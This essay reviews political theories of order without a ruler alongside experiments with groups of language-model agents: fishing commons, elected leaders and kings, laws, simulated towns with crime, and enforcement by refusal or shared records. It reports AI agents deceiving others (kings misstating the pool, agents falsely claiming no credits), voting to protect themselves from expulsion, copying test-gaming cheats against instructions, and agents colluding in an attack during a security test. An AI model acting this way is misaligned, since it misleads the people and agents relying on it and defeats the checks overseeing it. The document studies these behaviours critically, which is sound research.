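Some arrangements lie between anarchy and a single authority. The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "negarchy" for an order in which the members restrain one another by agreement, so that none can rule the rest. One of his examples is the United States before the Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney recommends such mutual restraints as an alternative to the global hierarchy he fears expansion into space would create.

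The American example also shows how such an order can fail. The states had never agreed on whether a member could leave, and when eleven of them tried, more than 600,000 people died in the war that followed. The European Union has a procedure for leaving, which Britain used to leave peacefully in 2020. But the EU has no army and relies on national governments to carry out most of its decisions, so it restrains its members less than a federal state does.

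A balance of power can also produce shared government. Olson argues that democracy is most likely to emerge by itself when no leader can defeat all the others. The rival groups must also be too intermingled to separate, because otherwise each leader could become the autocrat of a small territory. He thinks England met both conditions after its civil wars. No faction could impose its will in 1689, so all of them accepted a parliament that included them, and they protected themselves from one another with independent judges and a bill of rights.

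States could also give a central body authority over a single danger and keep their independence in everything else. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. Even a limited authority requires somebody to give up an advantage before the others have proved they will comply.

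Rules that each party can check for itself partly avoid this problem. In their arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to count the other's missiles, so neither had to trust the other or an international inspector. Verification works better the longer it takes to cheat. If a secret weapons programme has a 30% chance of discovery each year, one that takes five years has an 83% chance of discovery before it is finished. Engineered viruses and copied computer programs are small and quick to make, unlike missile silos and uranium plants, so satellites and inspectors offer much less protection against the technologies that Bostrom fears most.

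## AI agents sharing a resource without a ruler

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether groups of AI agents can look after a shared resource when nobody enforces limits on its use. Each agent is a language model, a program that reads a description of its situation and writes what it will do. Unlike simulated states, which follow a few rules that a programmer chose, language models can bargain, make promises and draw on what they have read about fishing villages. So they might manage as well as the farmers and irrigators Ostrom studied.

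### A lake that five agents can empty

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test that several later studies adapt. Five copies of the same AI model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months.

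The agents can take 50 tons from a full lake every month, or 10 each. Over a year each would catch 120 tons, six times what it would get if the group emptied the lake in the first month. But if each takes just 12 tons instead of 10, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents catch everything that is left. Each agent also has a strong incentive to overfish, because a ton it leaves in the lake can become two by the next month, but it can expect to catch only about a fifth of those, or 0.4 tons.

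Piatti and colleagues gave each model five runs in the fishery and five in each of two other settings with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept the fishery alive in all five runs, and no other combination of model and setting did as well. The resource survived some runs in eight other combinations and collapsed every time in the rest, which were more than three-quarters of the total. GPT-4o did best overall, sustaining the resource in 53% of its runs. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, reproduced the original claim that only large models sustain the resource.

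Survival did not guarantee a good yield. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo agents caught 109 tons each on average, but GPT-4o agents caught only 71, because they left more fish in the lake than they needed to.

Many of the failures seem to come from misunderstanding rather than greed. When a model chose a catch outside a group, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory describing what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups lasted four months longer on average. They present this as a form of moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, so the groups may have lasted longer just because the agents no longer had to calculate it.

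The four most successful models overused the resource 22% more when they couldn't talk. But talking gave only limited protection against a selfish newcomer. When an agent instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, survival fell from 53% to 33% and the average catch nearly halved. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no way to fine or exclude it.

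### Newer models

Newer models do better, although several of the tests used small, cheap ones. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of GovSim where an agent starves if it can't get 7 units of fish a round from its catch or savings. With plenty of fish and no laws, at least one agent reached the twelfth and last round in 73% of runs, and no agent starved in 53%.

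The details of the test can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o always kept GovSim's fishery alive. But in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight GPT-4o agents shared a stock that multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. Without a leader, they ruined it in every run, after about two of the six rounds.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a pool of $120. Groups of equal GPT-4o agents survived every run, as did equal groups using four of the other five models in the main results. But this game is easier than GovSim, where a fish left in the lake is worth nothing until somebody catches it. In Borah's game, an agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so taking $3 adds 1 to its payoff and immediately subtracts 0.75.

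*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by not telling agents how their actions led to payoffs. Agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and saw how others had fared. They also voted on a shared norm, written in plain language, which no official enforced. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or any agent starved. When the fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups lasted about 30 rounds.

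Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the design to find out what sustained cooperation. Groups that could neither learn from others' success nor vote on a norm lasted 16 rounds on average. Learning from others alone raised this only to 18, but voting alone raised it to 27. Imitation can be harmful because the agent doing best at the moment may be overfishing. With an agreed norm, everyone knew what to aim for and whom to punish, even though nobody had authority over the group.

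### Leaders who can only advise

In the experiment by Faulkner and colleagues, some groups of agents had no leader, some had the same leader throughout, and some elected one of four candidates each round. The leader wrote an agenda, reported what everyone caught and opened the discussion, but each agent still decided its own catch. The researchers used prompts to give leaders and candidates characters that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Across 640 runs with three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long.

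A group could do better still under a permanent leader if that leader was "prosocial", meaning it wanted the group to do well. Among GPT-4o groups, 90% survived under a permanent prosocial leader, 63% survived with elections, and none survived under a permanent competitive leader. Elections helped partly by keeping competitive leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

Comparing the groups that held elections with leaderless groups isn't entirely fair, because the former contained four agents with assigned characters, and the altruistic and prosocial ones caught little whether or not they won. The gain from elections may therefore come partly from having generous members. This problem matters less for the groups with one permanent leader. One agent's restraint cannot stop seven others from emptying the lake, so the leader's advice must have changed what the others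 did. Duffy and Kim had wondered whether a government that only recommended a level of defence could do as well as one that compelled it. The results from these groups suggest that advice alone can achieve a lot, at least among agents that are inclined to follow it.

### Bosses and kings

In Borah's other games, one of the four agents has special powers for up to twelve rounds. A boss chooses after seeing what the other three have taken, but has the same $30 limit. A king also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In a third version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs each. The proportion of runs that survived was 35% lower under a boss than in groups of equals, 73% lower under a king and 87% lower under a king who could lie. In the six models that Borah examined in detail, kings gave a false figure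 in 108 of 115 rounds.

Most of these kings did not leave enough for future rounds, although Olson's theory of the stationary bandit implies that a selfish ruler who expects to stay will do so. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what remained in the first round, which ended the game with a combined payoff of 42 for all four agents. Each GPT-4o-mini agent earned about 258 in the game between equals, far more than the king did, so taking so much was a mistake even for a selfish king. GPT-4o kings behaved more as Olson would predict. They took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last, when there were no later rounds to save for.

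Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for two models, and their behaviour hardly changed, which suggests they were not just imitating kings from their training data. A more serious limitation is that these kings have few of a ruler's powers. They cannot limit what others take, punish anyone or provide protection, and the agents cannot talk. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when one agent can take without limit, but weaker evidence about government.

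### Laws for a shrinking lake

Rehm's agents can write laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority approves. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 53% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. But after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

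In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units a round, enough for four of the five agents. Laws hardly helped, and at least one agent starved in nearly every run. The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely approved it. Laws with a preview of their effects that named the agent to be expelled made up 17% of proposals, and fewer than 2% of them passed. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Agents also protected themselves. When Qwen 3.5 122B proposed an expulsion law, it voted for the law 85% of the time if the law turned out to remove another agent and 3% of the time if it would remove Qwen itself.

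Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version of the game, each in 40 runs. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every expulsion law passed, but the share of runs without starvation rose only from 2.5% to 15%, which may be chance. When the models reasoned at length before acting, the share rose to 27.5%, and these groups always avoided starvation by expelling agents. A common treasury of 100 units also raised the share to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven runs without starvation. The treasury was enough to save everyone, since the shortfall is at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game, but most groups failed to distribute it in time.

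### Three kinds of authority compared

The next table compares these results. Equality is 1 when all agents receive the same amount. The figures from Faulkner and colleagues are for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, and those from Borah are averages over six models.

| Study | Authority | Runs that reached the end | Total yield (no authority = 100) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
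| Faulkner and colleagues | None | 0% | 100 | 0.76 |
| | Elected leader | 63% | 151 | 0.79 |
| | Appointed leader, average of four characters | 53% | 142 | 0.85 |
| Rehm, plentiful fish | None | 73% | 100 | 0.92 |
| | Laws by majority vote | 85% | 114 | 0.96 |
| Rehm, too few fish | None | 20% | 100 | 0.92 |
| | Laws by majority vote | 25% | 109 | 0.91 |
| | One agent makes the laws | 28% | 109 | 0.89 |
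| Borah | None | 90% | 100 | 0.99 |
| | Imposed boss | 47% | 69 | 0.95 |
| | Imposed king | 23% | 34 | 0.89 |

In all three comparisons, agents with an authority they chose did at least as well on survival and yield as agents with none, though the gain was tiny when fish were scarce. Imposed authorities ranged from helpful to disastrous. The difference seems to depend more on the authority's powers than on how it got the position. The appointed leaders gave advice, whereas the king could empty the pool. No study has given elected and imposed rulers the same power to take from the pool, which would be the fairest test of whether elections restrain rulers.

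Results were less equal under elected leaders than under a permanent prosocial leader (equality of 0.97). Groups that held elections had a wider mix of characters, and their competitive members caught much more than their altruistic ones.

### Reputation, contracts and mediators

Agents can also use mechanisms that leave each of them free to act as before. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these mechanisms using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In single-round games without any mechanism, all the recent models almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

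Under repetition, the same players meet again. Under reputation, players change partners each round but can see a partner's recent record. A mediator follows a published plan to choose moves for the players who delegate to it. A contract sets payments between players based on their actions. The players proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after better-scoring models repeatedly replace worse ones.

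| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed cooperators when there was no mechanism but favoured them under repetition, mediation and contracts, so competition does not always erode cooperation. Mediation and contracts did best in the mixed population, but both rely on outside enforcement. The simulation always collects contract payments and never lets a mediator depart from its plan. Agents under anarchy would have to find someone to do this, and that enforcer might become an authority. Repetition needs no enforcer, and it worked nearly as well once the worst models were gone.

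The weakness of reputation is harder to explain. Every new partner could see an agent's record, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. In the earlier model of strangers who may know about a cheat, this means k is 1 and δ is 0.8, well above the level at which honesty is the better strategy. Yet the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They seem to have read the records without rewarding good behaviour, so agents had little to gain from a good reputation.

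Reputation may work better when agents can act on it by choosing their partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites an experiment with a system called RepuNet, in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents could break off links with defectors. Ng and Shen's own study put 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents in a market for 200 rounds. Each agent made one of three goods, wanted the other two, and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added traders that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

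In Ng and Shen's market, honest traders gained 1,556 on average with a mediator, 1,352 when they could change trading partners, and 1,209 when they could only talk. Talk alone sustained cooperation well, although Ng and Shen begin by arguing that it cannot. Honest traders' gains fell only from 318 in the first fifty rounds to 283 in the last fifty. One likely reason is that agents traded repeatedly with the same neighbours and remembered who had cheated them, so they could retaliate, like the two miners.

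Several formal mechanisms did worse than talk alone. Reputation scores yielded 1,105, complaints to a court 852 and paying to punish cheats 685. Contracts, the best mechanism in CoopEval, yielded 1,130. They were optional and took several steps to arrange. About 30% of proposed contracts were rejected or expired, and agents broke about a fifth of those that came due. The market with contracts had less than a quarter as many trades as the market with only talk. The mediator, by contrast, was free and took a single step to use. An external regulator that fined and suspended offenders produced the most equal market but gained honest traders only 1,288.

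### Small groups, familiar games and few runs

Ng and Shen ran each condition once, so most of the smaller gaps between mechanisms could be luck. GovSim and Borah's study used five runs per model, which is still few, because a group that would collapse 30% of the time has a 17% chance of surviving all five. Piatti and colleagues, Borah, and Faulkner and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next word, so repeated runs may be nearly identical.

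The models may also recognise the games. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is because the game appears so often in their training text. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs for a similar reason. A model that limits its fishing because it has read about the tragedy of the commons might not limit its use of a shared resource such as computing power or a customer's attention.

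Much of the agents' behaviour depends on their instructions. Ng and Shen told their agents that they had no loyalty to anyone, while the agents in GovSim had instructions to maximise their long-term income. In Rehm's tests, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. These results therefore describe models under particular instructions, and an owner who wanted a ruthless agent could probably write a prompt that produced one.

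Most groups were also small and uniform. The commons studies used four to twenty agents, usually copies of a single model. Copies may find it easier to agree than agents from rival companies would. Size caused trouble even within that range, as twenty GPT-4.1 agents without a leader ruined their stock in the first round of every run. Rodrik's objection that self-enforcing agreements do not scale up therefore remains untested for groups of thousands of AI agents.

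Agents in the shared lakes and pools cannot attack each other or seize what another has already caught, unlike agents in the guns-and-butter model. A group can expel a member only by passing a law, and an agent that overfishes gains nothing that would help it defeat the others.

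## AI agents living under rules that nobody enforces

Researchers have also built simulated settlements in which language models can rob or hit one another, and some of these settlements have laws but no police. These settlements are closer to Hobbes's state of nature than the fishing games are, because an agent that behaves well can still lose its property to one that doesn't.

### Nine agents and a sovereign

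*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang et al., 2024) tests whether AI agents would submit to a ruler to escape constant robbery. Nine agents, all run by GPT-3.5, each start with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent can farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent, which can resist or concede. An agent one standard deviation stronger than its opponent wins a fight only 55% of the time.

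A victim that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate. The robber can take whatever it likes from the subordinate, and is supposed to protect the subordinate from everyone else. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single sovereign. Dai and colleagues also varied the settings and compared average behaviour before and after the sovereign emerged across 85 runs.

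| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39% | 4% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade offers | 13% | 23% |

The rules of the simulation produce much of this result, so it is weaker support for Hobbes than it seems. Surrender is permanent. A subordinate can never resist its superior, and if the superior later surrenders, all its subordinates go with it. The number of independent groups can therefore fall but never rise, and eight surrenders are enough to leave one ruler. Most resistance must also stop then, because nobody may resist the sovereign.

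The instructions push the agents in the same direction. The agents are told that they are self-centred and free of ethical restraints, that a successful robbery often brings more food and a higher social position, and that a victim should concede after losing to the same robber many times. The agents have little need to rob for food, since 10 units of land yield an average of 5 units of food a day and an agent eats only 1.

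The software also makes the agents keep their promises to obey, so it acted as an enforcer from the start. A better test would let subordinates rebel or change superiors, as Icelandic farmers could.

Two other results weaken the comparison with Hobbes. Agents offered to trade more often under the sovereign, but accepted only 30% of offers, compared with 33% before, so they don't seem to have trusted one another more. Also, when Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable words, the agents only robbed and resisted, and a single ruler emerged late or not at all.

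### Five towns with the same laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended experiment, in which ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could walk between more than 40 places, talk, write blog posts, propose laws and vote on them. They could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings, although their instructions called all of these crimes. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading the others that they had achieved something.

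The town had nobody to enforce its laws. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who later rebuilt the town, report in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that these complaints had no effect and no crime led to a punishment. The residents could have changed this, because the software carried out any proposal that won 70% approval, even one to remove an agent.

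Akkil and colleagues ran five towns that differed only in the models behind the agents. The crime totals in the table come from a graph by Emergence AI, the company that made the simulation, as reproduced on the blog alphai.cz (2026). Fortune (2026) gives the same totals for Gemini and GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
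| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Some proposals, no votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals, most votes in favour |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | Most activity, about 55% in favour |

The four towns that each ran on a single model show every combination of order and survival. Claude's agents kept the peace and survived. GPT-5-mini's agents also kept the peace, but they neglected their energy and the run ended after seven days. The Grok and Gemini agents were equally violent, averaging about 46 crimes a day in each town, but the Grok agents were all dead within four days while the Gemini agents survived.

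Agents in this town die only from lack of energy or by a vote, so violence cannot kill them directly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the published logs that the deaths appear to have come from lack of energy, and that some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. The end of the Grok town is therefore poor evidence that crime destroys a society without police, as the model may simply have been bad at looking after itself.

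Claude's town is better evidence that order can last without enforcement. On the first day, its agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. By the end, they had added 32 articles to the constitution. But ten copies of one model may agree because they think alike, and their 98% approval rate suggests they did not examine proposals very critically.

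Claude's agents were also less honest than one would expect from the crime figures. Akkil and colleagues checked the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent with credits told others that it had none and would soon shut down. No other town had as many confirmed deceptions. The count is inflated because one lie told to five agents counts as five, and the comparison with the Grok agents is uneven because they died sooner and had less time to lie. Still, the agents followed the laws against violence and theft much better than the law against deception, which is harder to detect.

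### The same models in mixed company

The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents committed crimes there and in that model's own town.

| Model | Crimes as a share of actions in its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
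| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the society around it. Grok's crime rate was much lower in the mixed town, but the roles it played there could also explain the fall. Each agent in these towns has an assigned role, and in the mixed town Grok played only three of the ten: a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. In its own town Grok also played Anchor, whose instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", and Flora, who manipulates the economy. Both were fighting within the first 90 minutes. Without figures for the same three roles in both towns, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to Grok's neighbours.

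The change in Claude's behaviour comes from a single agent, Kade. A Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened the arsonist and stole from it twice, but committed no other crimes in over 4,000 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that the agent adopted the standards of those around it. Kade's behaviour looks at least as much like retaliation by a victim with no court to turn to. Theorists of order without a ruler expect such retaliation from a cooperative agent.

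Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the residents may have begun to restrain one another. According to alphai.cz, however, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. This is a simpler explanation, since few potential criminals or victims were left.

The crime totals are also uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352. Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and say the general pattern was consistent, but they report detailed results from only one run of each. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best. They also gave agents a reason to be violent by telling them that physical dominance could restore an agent's influence, although they added that violence was a crime.

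### Punishing crimes or refusing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested the effect of enforcing the rules. They work for CoordX, which makes software for keeping shared records, and they designed the system they tested. To limit bias from this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their data. They could not get the original program, so they built a smaller version of the town that ran ten agents for two or three simulated days. They used a Grok model for all the agents because the original Grok town had been so violent.

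Their first study compared towns without enforcement, towns where the software recorded every action with a digital signature, and towns where it also refused to carry out crimes. Signatures alone made little difference, with 9 crimes per run instead of 12. Refusal necessarily reduced crimes to zero, because the software ignored every command to punch, threaten, steal or burn. One of the three towns with refusal still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

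Some other towns allowed a limited number of each kind of crime. In one of these, the agents reached the limit on threats and started punching one another instead. A system that blocks harmful acts therefore has to cover every kind, which is easy with four crime commands and much harder in a world where agents can invent new ways to do harm.

The second study compared refusal with punishment. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report led to an immediate penalty. In some towns the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales solve such crimes, while in others the signed record proved every genuine report. To make crime worthwhile, Hyland-Wood and colleagues also let crime raise an agent's influence, which increased the agent's wages. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

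| Arrangement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment, proof from the signed record | 251 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Punishment did not reduce crime overall. When punishment was possible, Anchor committed more crimes, while the other nine agents committed fewer, and fewest when proof was certain. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict, which its role called for, and it often attacked the agents who had reported it. Anchor committed 90% of the crimes across the whole study.

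In most of these towns, few victims walked to the police station. The third study therefore let agents report crimes from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. When proof was uncertain, agents proved 42% of their reports and there were 154 crimes. With the signed record, they proved 92% and there were 118 crimes. But punished agents typically committed another crime within one simulated hour, usually at their next opportunity, since each agent acted once an hour.

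Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment did not deter the agents who received it. Their own figures suggest that it wouldn't have deterred a calculating criminal either. A threat gained its author 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost 210. If proof is certain, crime stops paying only when the chance of a report exceeds

80/210 = 38%

Proof of a threat was uncertain and succeeded 48.6% of the time. At that rate, victims would have had to report 78% of threats to cancel out the offenders' gains. They reported about a third, so offenders still gained from crime in both kinds of town. A heavier penalty might have deterred an agent that cared about influence, though perhaps not Anchor.

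It is also hard to tell how much of an agent's behavior comes from the model and how much from the role. In Emergence World's mixed town, where Gemini played Anchor, Anchor committed only 3 of the 237 crimes, although an agent with the same instructions offended persistently in another town. These studies therefore mainly show how one model behaves when told to provoke conflict, and they do not show that AI agents in general ignore punishment.

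### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies, a single honest program decided which actions to refuse as crimes for all the agents. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and compared two ways of checking their actions.

With a central host, one organisation ran the town. It blocked crimes, kept the only record and judged all complaints. With a shared record, each of the three organisations ran its own checks. An agent's action took effect only if the other two organisations both accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if the two organisations that didn't run the accused agent both confirmed the crime.

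In half the runs, the researchers made Anchor's organisation cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and regularly accused innocent agents from the other two organisations.

| Who checked actions | Did one organisation cheat? | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host | No | 0 | None made |
| Central host | Yes | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations | No | 0 | None made |
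| All three organisations | Yes | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host did as well as the shared record. A dishonest one did the other organisations more harm than good, because it punished their innocent members as well as protecting the guilty. It also rejected all 42 genuine complaints. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, and 39 of the victims belonged to its own organisation, so even that organisation's agents lost the protection an honest host would have given them.

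These results mostly follow from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. A host that controls the only record can falsify it, and an organisation whose approval doesn't count cannot approve its own crimes. The experiment still clearly demonstrates that several parties can enforce a rule without a ruler if each can block the others. This arrangement resembles the mutual restraint that Deudney calls negarchy.

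Mutual vetoes have weaknesses that this study did not test. An organisation that can block a rival's crimes can also block its legitimate actions, but the cheating organisation in the experiment treated the other two's actions fairly. Under the rule for complaints, two organisations that lied together could apparently convict an innocent agent from the third. The method also works only for actions that have to pass through the shared system, such as a payment or a change to a common file, which the organisations can refuse to accept. It cannot block a physical attack.

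The victims of the dishonest host neither stopped complaining nor struck back, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none succeeded. They attempted about as many crimes against the host's agents as they had when the host was honest, and nobody proposed expelling a member of the organisation that cheated. This is some evidence against expecting AI agents to restrain their rulers without help, although two days gave them little time to organise.

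### How cheating spreads

Agents can also stop following a rule because they see others break it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the 17 experiments, all the agents used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

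When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Many agents cheated even after seeing that a cheat had been caught. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it. An AI reviewer that checked each submission rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks an accepted cheat acts as permission. It also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that the system had rejected.

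Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheating agent's influence could reach. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

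Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that the test was faulty. When they did, only 12% of agents were cheating at the end. In a separate experiment with small teams, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to follow it. A single warning reduced this number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Gossip and disapproval may therefore preserve a norm among AI agents, as they do in foraging bands, but they work best before the offence appears to have official approval.

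The cheating ended when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Some models may be immune, at least to this temptation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crime in Emergence World's mixed town, so crime did not spread there the way Vaid's cheats did. This may be because the cheats solved a problem that every agent in the network had, while burning down a library did not help any agent with its task. Agents may be more likely to copy an offence that helps them complete their own task.

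### Small stakes and weak agents

We can learn less about stability from these settlements than their dramatic outcomes suggest. Claude's peaceful town lasted 15 days, but nobody tested whether it would recover from a disturbance. Akkil and colleagues say that their platform can introduce a hostile agent or a sudden shortage, and either would have been a good test. Without one, we don't know whether the town was dynamically stable or just undisturbed. Gizmodo reports that crime in the Gemini town was still increasing when the experiment ended, so that town had not settled. Cheating in Vaid's networks had also risen in every round until the agents changed problems.

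The towns are an even weaker test of whether one agent would take control. An agent in Emergence World could not conquer others or build an army. It could steal credits, but unlike captured land, these did not make its next attack more likely to succeed. The survival of ten independent agents there does not support balance-of-power theory, because none of them could have eliminated the rest.

The town also has only ten residents, so one troublemaker can account for nearly all the crime. A larger population might include many troublemakers or learn to avoid them. Lee and colleagues argue that a valid society of AI agents would need a large population, shared rules, real autonomy and separate objectives that each agent pursues even when they conflict with the other agents' objectives. They think no existing system has all of these.

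The agents may also behave differently when the consequences are real. An agent that knows it is in a game has little reason to avoid a punch or a lost credit, and may play a violent role because its instructions invite it to. An agent that manages a company's money would have different instructions and could do more harm. Whether a model is peaceful or violent in a simulated town might therefore not predict whether it would be careful or ruthless in business.

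Stronger agents might not stay within the rules of the simulation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave their agents no way to attack the record, so refusal was certain to work. They also describe a real incident from 2026. During a security test with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared store of software packages. Most of the agents active there joined an attack, and human security teams had to discover it.

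Capable agents can use the same freedom to settle conflicts. In an experiment by Anthropic, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe, agents in a dispute over territory proposed and ran their own performance contest. The losers stood down without anyone forcing them to. But the winner had chosen the performance measures, which favoured it.
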